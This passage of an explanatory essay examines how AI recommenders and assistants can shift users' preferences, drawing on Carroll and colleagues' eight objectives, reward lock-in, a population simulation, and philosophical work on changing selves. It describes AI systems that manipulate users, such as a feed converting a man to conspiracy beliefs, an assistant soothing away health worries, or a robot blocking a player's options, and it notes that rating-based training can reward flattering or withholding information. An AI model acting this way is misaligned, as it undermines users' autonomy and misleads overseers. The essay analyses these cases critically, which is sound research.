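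No published test seems to have used a safe-shift penalty or a path-specific objective on a live platform, but researchers have tried simpler alternatives to ranking by engagement. *Bonsai* (2025) cites work in which moving antidemocratic posts down reduced hostility between parties without making the feed worse for users. In an experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people saw pairs of feeds made from their own Twitter posts feed, one ranked for engagement and the other by a particular value, and tried to identify the value-based one. Recognizing such a ranking matters if people are to choose one for themselves, but the experiment did not test whether it would change their tastes less than engagement ranking does.

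## Which of a person's changing preferences should judge the system

Every method for limiting influence relies on someone's judgment of the result. A penalty based on initial tastes uses the judgment of the person as they were at the start, and a path-specific objective uses that of the person as they would have been without the system. Hindsight ratings come from the person afterward, and an overseer's approval comes from someone else. Even a feed trained on clicks with no penalty relies on the viewer's judgment at the moment of each click. The choice of judge matters in a case like that of Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about fast food. She would have been horrified by this change at the start, but she is content with it at the end.

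In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose which of a person's changing preferences a system should be judged by. Each one either rewards the system for influencing people in ways they might well object to or rules out so much that the system may be unable to do anything useful.

### The reluctant poet

In one of the paper's examples, adapted from Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to start writing, but if he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

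In the paper, the Derek who hates poetry scores each step of it at −10. Suppose the ambitious Derek would score a step of poetry at +10, and both would score a step without it at 0. Whenever the assistant encourages Derek, he is an unhappy poet at the next step, and whenever it leaves him alone, he stops writing and his old ambition returns. The table covers five steps and starts with an ambitious Derek who isn't yet writing.

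| What the assistant does | Score by the ambitious Derek | Score by Derek as he is at each step | Score by Derek as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages him at every step | +40 | −40 | −40 |
| Encourages him for four steps, then stops | +40 | −40 | +40 |

An assistant that serves Derek's initial wish will encourage him, and he will spend four of the five steps hating his life. Even a system scored by someone's first preferences can have a reason to change them. In this case, the assistant can give the ambitious Derek what he wants only by turning him into someone who no longer wants it.

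The result is stranger if we score by the final Derek's preferences, because the best policy is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then stop. His ambition returns at that point, so he looks back with approval on four steps of writing that he didn't enjoy.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit used the young poet to distinguish two kinds of wish. If you want to go swimming this evening, you probably want to go only if you still feel like it then. But a young man who wishes to be a poet may want to write at 50 whether or not he will still want to. An assistant could ask Derek which kind of wish he has. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly record his answer, because its reward functions score what happens to people but not changes in their preferences.

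### Eight ways to score a changing person

Seven of the eight objectives add up a score for each step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(\text{what happens at step } t)$$

They differ in which of the person's views, $\theta$, is used for scoring, or in which policies and how many steps count. The eighth uses a comparison instead of the sum. The table shows what a system following each one would do with Derek, and with Bob, whom a feed can turn into a conspiracy theorist.

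| Objective | Whose view scores each step | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's view at that step | Convert him, if at least three steps count | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person's view at the end | Convert him | Encourage him, then stop at the last step |
| Initial | The person's view at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural-shift | The view the person would have held at that step without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
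| Constrained | The person's view at that step, but only policies that leave the natural course unchanged are allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The person's current view, with only one step counted | Leave him alone | Either, because the cost comes a step later |
| Privileged | One view chosen as the right one | Depends on the view | Depends on the view |
| Pareto | Every view the person could come to hold | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

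The **real-time** objective is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. It protects Derek, who is miserable while writing, but fails Bob, whose later approval outweighs his first objection.

The **final** objective relies on hindsight, which is often better informed. But it ignores the person's earlier preferences, so it favors converting Bob even when only one step counts. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this objective if each word is treated as a step, because raters judge a reply after reading all of it. A reply can therefore earn a good rating by flattering raters or hiding information from them as they read.

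The **initial** objective is meant to remove the reward for changing people, but Derek's case shows that it can fail. The **natural-shift** objective allows for changes that would happen anyway, but it also fails in Derek's case, because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant. It fails again for the reader who becomes disillusioned by clickbait. She would have kept trusting the feed if it had shown her ordinary news, and a trusting reader scores clickbait above news. The feed therefore shows her clickbait forever, even after she comes to dislike it.

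The **constrained** objective prevents influence by definition, because the system may please people only in ways that let their preferences develop as they would have without it. In most of the paper's examples, the only such policy is to do nothing. A tutor under this rule could not make students like algebra more than they would have without the tutor. The **myopic** objective removes the reward for slow influence, but not the reward for clickbait or flattery.

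The **privileged** objective uses a single standard throughout, such as what the person would want if they were calm and fully informed. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is a well-known proposal of this kind, based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. If the standard is right, it settles which preferences should judge the system. But someone has to choose the standard, no one can put a real person in the ideal state to learn what they would say, and a system can still move people away from the chosen view in order to satisfy it. For example, if Derek's ambition were the privileged view, the assistant would make him a poet and leave him hating poetry.

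The **Pareto** rule takes a different approach. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every view $\theta$ that the person could come to hold scores it at least as high as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_\theta \,\Big|\, \pi\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_\theta \,\Big|\, \pi_{\text{noop}}\right] \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that no other beats. One policy beats another if it is better by at least one view and at least as good by all the others. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whether undecided, a cook or a teacher, Taylor would think that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so an assistant may push Taylor toward either career.

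Such agreement is rare. The rule stops the AI trainer from nudging Diana off the couch, because the tired Diana objects. It also gives a veto to versions of a person who may never exist. If a system became able to turn Diana into someone who despised exercise, that Diana's view would count against the nudge even if nobody intended to create her. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed the rule, suggest that when only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

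A better formula may not exist. Bob's case and Diana's have the same numbers and the same rules of change, so any formula that uses only these will give the same answer for both. If the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, that answer will be wrong for one of them. To tell the cases apart, a designer needs to know something else about the change, such as how it came about or what the person came to want.

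### Lock-in

Suppose a company learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, then trains a system to satisfy them. The system scores highest by keeping him one. If he drifts back to his old view and no longer wants conspiracy content, it scores highest by converting him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year doesn't necessarily help, because the system has kept him a believer and he will say he wants to remain one.

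Lock-in can also stop a change before it starts. The same paper describes a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who at first enjoys only delivering finished soups. Putting an onion in a pot would raise the team's score, but the player would then begin to enjoy working with onions. A robot trained on the player's original tastes does best by blocking the player's way to the pot.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* follows the same problem across a population. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant that keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user toward it. Meanwhile, the values that work best in the surrounding society slowly change. For a single user and steady change at speed $v$, the distance by which the user lags behind is

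$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w}\, v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $\lambda$ is how quickly it updates its record of the user, and $w$ is how quickly the user learns from the world.

With the researchers' usual settings ($\lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$), the lag is $20v$ without a pull, $40v$ with a pull of 0.1, and $120v$ with a pull of 0.5. If the assistant updates its record five times as fast, the lag with a pull of 0.5 falls to $40v$. After a sudden, extreme change in the simulated society, people whose assistants pulled weakly recovered quickly, while those whose assistants pulled strongly stayed out of step and kept using them, since the assistants still agreed with them.

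The simulation assumes that assistants pull people toward their past, so it can't show that real ones do. It also measures success by how well people's values fit their surroundings. If a society were becoming crueler, a person whose assistant kept them from becoming crueler too would count as maladapted. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary, so how harmful lock-in is depends on whether the values people would otherwise have adopted are better than the ones they keep.

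### Earlier and later selves

Philosophers have long debated which of a person's selves has authority. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit a great deal of land and intends to give it to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals by then, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. Alice did much the same when she told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food.

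Many people feel that the nobleman's wife should keep her promise, even against her husband's present wishes, but fewer feel that a woman of 50 should become a ballerina because she promised herself at six that she would. Both promises reflect an earlier self's wishes, so that can't explain the difference. People seem to be judging the ideals, the promise, or how the later person came to abandon those ideals.

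According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit considered whether someone could evaluate a life from no particular point in time, and concluded that this was impossible in practice because every evaluation is made at some particular time. The present self always makes the decision, but that doesn't show that its judgment deserves more weight, particularly if an AI system has just changed it.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise. A person should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. For Bob, the answer then depends on the weights. With the scores from his example, a weight of $w$ for the original Bob and a weight of $1-w$ for the converted one, showing the conspiracy content is better when

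$$-100w + 100(1-w) > 10w - 100(1-w),$$

that is, when $w$ is below about 0.65. Equal weights would convert him. The weights also don't remove the disputed assumption that a point is worth the same to both Bobs.

Carroll and colleagues admire this approach but have two doubts. A person who sets new weights at each decision may make plans and then abandon them. They also find it unclear how to separate the weights from the values, since the −100 that the original Bob gives conspiracy content may already reflect how little he cares about the happiness of a future conspiracy theorist. AI adds a further problem, because Pettigrew wrote about people choosing for themselves, while a system that chooses for someone can help determine which future selves will exist to be counted.

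L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is more skeptical. Some experiences, such as having a child, change what people value in ways they can't foresee. Paul argues that people therefore can't choose these experiences rationally by predicting how much they will value the result. An AI system might use records of others who made the same choice to predict the outcome better than the person can. It would still need a rule for whether to judge that outcome by the person's values before or after the change.

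Cass Sunstein and Paul have suggested that nudging people's choices is legitimate if it leaves them better off by their own later judgment. Pettigrew objected that a nudge can manipulate people into approving of it, so he asked for their agreement both before and after the nudge. The assistant that soothed Alice passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's. The Pareto rule extends Pettigrew's test from a single nudge to a whole policy.

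### Preferences shaped by what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls this an adaptive preference. The fox's desire shrinks to fit its options without the fox noticing. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, which he regards as compatible with autonomy.

Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get, make satisfaction an unreliable measure of a system's success. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum pointed out that people who live with severe deprivation may come to want very little and so seem satisfied with what they have. A feed could produce a mild version of this. If it stops showing documentaries and a viewer loses interest in them, her satisfaction with the remaining videos is weak evidence that the feed serves her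 well.

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) replies that many such preferences are rational. A runner who injures a knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to a smaller set of options, and it would be odd to discount her love of swimming. Bruckner judges whether such a preference is worthwhile by whether the person endorses it. This test works well for the swimmer, but it is less reassuring when the same influence that narrowed someone's options has also shaped what they endorse.

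Restoring documentaries to the viewer's feed can help show why she became indifferent to them. If she starts watching them again, her indifference depended on their absence. If she doesn't, she may have a new and settled taste, or the feed may have changed her so thoroughly that restoring the options doesn't reveal its influence.

### How the preference arose

Some philosophers look at how a preference formed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman considers whether the person resisted the process that produced a desire, or would have resisted it if they had paid attention to it. The person's reflection on that process has to be reasonably clear, free of self-deception and of influences that impair it. A student would probably not mind learning exactly how a tutor got her interested in algebra, but someone who learned that a feed spaced out its best clips to keep him swiping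 would probably object.

L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) applies a similar idea to well-being. Sumner holds that a person's life goes well when they are authentically happy with it, meaning their satisfaction is informed and autonomous. This standard excludes people who are happy only because they don't know something important or because others trained them to expect nothing better. Alice might no longer be content if she learned why her assistant had been so soothing.

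In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others aren't, so AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The requirement not to prevent legitimate changes rules out locking in people's current values, which a rule against influence alone might encourage. One measure of legitimacy she has proposed is how far people determine the change for themselves. This helps with covert manipulation, but it helps less with the nobleman, because his younger self's choice to bind him and his older self's choice to break free would both be self-determined.

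Researchers already apply standards like these to real conversations. When Sharma and colleagues searched chats with Claude for distorted value judgments, their automated classifier looked for a shift that users "do not endorse or that conflicts with their authentic values". A shift alone didn't count as distortion, because the instructions recognized that people naturally refine their values through reflection and dialogue. The reference to authentic values is meant to cover users who endorse a shift that they shouldn't. But the classifier then has to infer a person's authentic values from one transcript, where the person's statements may already reflect the chatbot's influence.

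### Three people who end up satisfied

The standards are easiest to compare in cases where the person would have rejected the result at first and is glad of it later.

- A streaming service gradually mixes string quartets into the playlists of a listener who finds them dull, and after a year she loves them.
- A feed of clips that a man barely enjoys leads him to check it forty times a day. He wants to keep the habit and regrets nothing.
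- A chatbot argues a woman out of her belief that the Moon landings were faked. She had not wanted to give it up.

The third case is realistic. Tomašev and colleagues cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

| Standard | String quartets | Empty feed | Moon landings |
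|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self approves | No | No | No |
| The later self approves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both approve | No | No | No |
| The change doesn't come from having fewer options | Passes | May fail | Passes |
| The person wouldn't have resisted the process if they had understood it | Probably passes | Probably fails | Depends on how the chatbot argued |
| The thing the person came to want or believe is good or true | Passes | Fails | Passes |

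Asking which self approves can't distinguish these cases, because the answers in each column are the same. Most people would want to distinguish them, so they need a standard based on the process, the result or both.

The Moon case shows that a bad process can produce a good result. If the chatbot persuaded the woman with fabricated photographs, she now believes something true, but the same method could as easily have led her to a falsehood, and she would have grounds for complaint if she found out. If it showed her real evidence and answered her objections, her change of mind fits what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls informed preferences: what someone would want if they knew more. She never valued her old belief for its own sake, at least if she cared about knowing what happened.

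Appealing to informed preferences doesn't help with the string quartets, because the listener may have learned nothing that makes her new taste more rational than her old one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a change in values, unlike a discovery about how to serve them, doesn't make the new preferences more informed than the old ones.

Pure preference theories and hybrid theories of well-being disagree about whether it matters what the listener learns to enjoy. Suppose the service had used the same method to teach her to love advertising jingles, and that her new taste was just as strong, just as easy to satisfy and just as acceptable to her when she learned how it had come about. A theory that counts only the fulfilment of preferences implies that she is equally well off in both cases, even if it excludes preferences with a bad history. A hybrid theory allows for the possibility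 that she is better off with the quartets, because she enjoys something worthwhile.

Parfit's way of excluding the addict's desires doesn't work for the empty feed, because the man watching it regrets nothing. A preference theorist can still condemn the feed by counting only preferences that were formed in a better way. A hybrid theorist can condemn it because the clips are worthless, and a hedonist can condemn it because the man hardly enjoys them.

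The hybrid theorist's answer about jingles requires somebody to decide that string quartets are better, and in practice it would be a company with a catalog to promote. Preference theories are attractive largely because they don't require anyone to make that decision. A compromise is to rely on the quality of the result only where people with very different tastes agree about it, as they mostly do about true beliefs and about clips that even their viewers don't enjoy. The service would then have no special justification for teaching people to love quartets, but no reason to avoid it either, as long as it told them what it was doing.

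### The objection that no baseline is neutral

Kanwal and Tran collect reasons to doubt that any preference has a neutral origin, though asking how a preference arose seems to assume that some do. People's core values reflect how secure life was when they were young. Teenagers give more weight to novelty and their peers' approval, and older people to close relationships. Friends and neighbors determine which ideas a person encounters. Feminist and critical race scholars argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and family life, and that we therefore can't take existing preferences at face value. Any design that structures interaction makes some actions easier and others harder.

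The baselines that researchers use are no more neutral. Carroll and colleagues list a chronological feed, a different recommender, random recommendations, and no platform at all. The objection is that if every preference has been shaped by something, it is arbitrary to complain about an AI system in particular.

Two influences can differ in ways that matter even if both change people. A teacher and a con artist both change what people believe, but people who discover how they were influenced generally keep what the teacher taught them and usually reject what the con artist led them to believe. Medicine routinely makes such distinctions. Kanwal and Tran note that the rules of informed consent separate a patient's own choices from those made under coercion or because of illness, without assuming that anyone's choices are free of influence.

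Comparisons like this need criteria that people can check. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes several, and argues that they should become stricter as a system's power over preferences grows. People should know about the influence, be able to contest and reverse it, and endorse it on reflection. Developers should also measure well-being independently of the preferences the system has shaped. By these criteria, a service that labels its string quartets as an experiment and offers a button to end it does better than one that doesn't, whatever the listener's taste would otherwise have been.

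The idea that preferences should survive reflection comes from particular cultures and schools of thought, and some traditions put obedience or loyalty first. Reversibility isn't always desirable either, since people don't want a cure for addiction to be easy to undo. So these features need defending, and different communities may weigh them differently, but it doesn't follow that all influences are equally good. Someone who believed that would have no reason to object if the system made them believe the opposite.

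### Judging the assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems that help people over long periods. The usual view, which they call "preferentist", treats human values as preferences, rationality as satisfying them, and alignment as matching them. They argue that averaging over a person's successive selves doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves open how much weight each self should get and ignores the unity that makes them one person. They propose judging a system by the standards of its role, which for a general assistant are the standards of a good assistant.

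Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice rather than pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind a request and lets them develop through exploration and reflection, without manipulating them or holding them fixed. It also takes other people's interests into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think current training already works partly this way, because the people who rate chatbot replies usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it satisfies their own desires.

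This helps with Derek's case. In the formal model, his assistant can only encourage him or leave him alone. A good human assistant would tell him that he may well hate the life of a poet, suggest that he try it for a month, and ask him afterward. This would still influence Derek, but it would give him the information that makes his two selves disagree and leave the decision to him.

Saying that an assistant should allow values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways leaves open the original question of which ways are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the people affected should negotiate the standards, as they do for doctors or lawyers. Negotiated standards can be fair even where philosophers disagree, but assistants may influence the negotiators too. For example, millions of people who have grown used to a flattering assistant may sincerely agree that a good assistant should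 flatter its users.

Writing in 2026 has mostly extended the criticism of preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that even methods designed to represent many viewpoints still treat preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as static. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) warns that satisfying people's revealed preferences "shapes people rather than serving them" if the system helped produce those preferences. That is too strong as a general rule, since the listener who loves her quartets may be well served, but the paper is right that her satisfaction can't be the evidence that she is.

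*Position* (2026) goes further and argues that human preferences often harm societies even when they are coherent and locally accepted. It would hold AI to a minimum standard based on what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would want to encounter: accurate instead of flattering, honest instead of validating, and competent instead of merely reassuring. This is a privileged objective that takes people's aspirations as the chosen view. It has the advantage of being modest, since people who disagree about poetry, music or politics may still agree that they don't want an assistant to deceive them. An assistant held to this standard could not have given Alice empty reassurance. The standard would not settle whether to encourage Derek, because an assistant can be accurate, honest and competent whether or not it encourages him.
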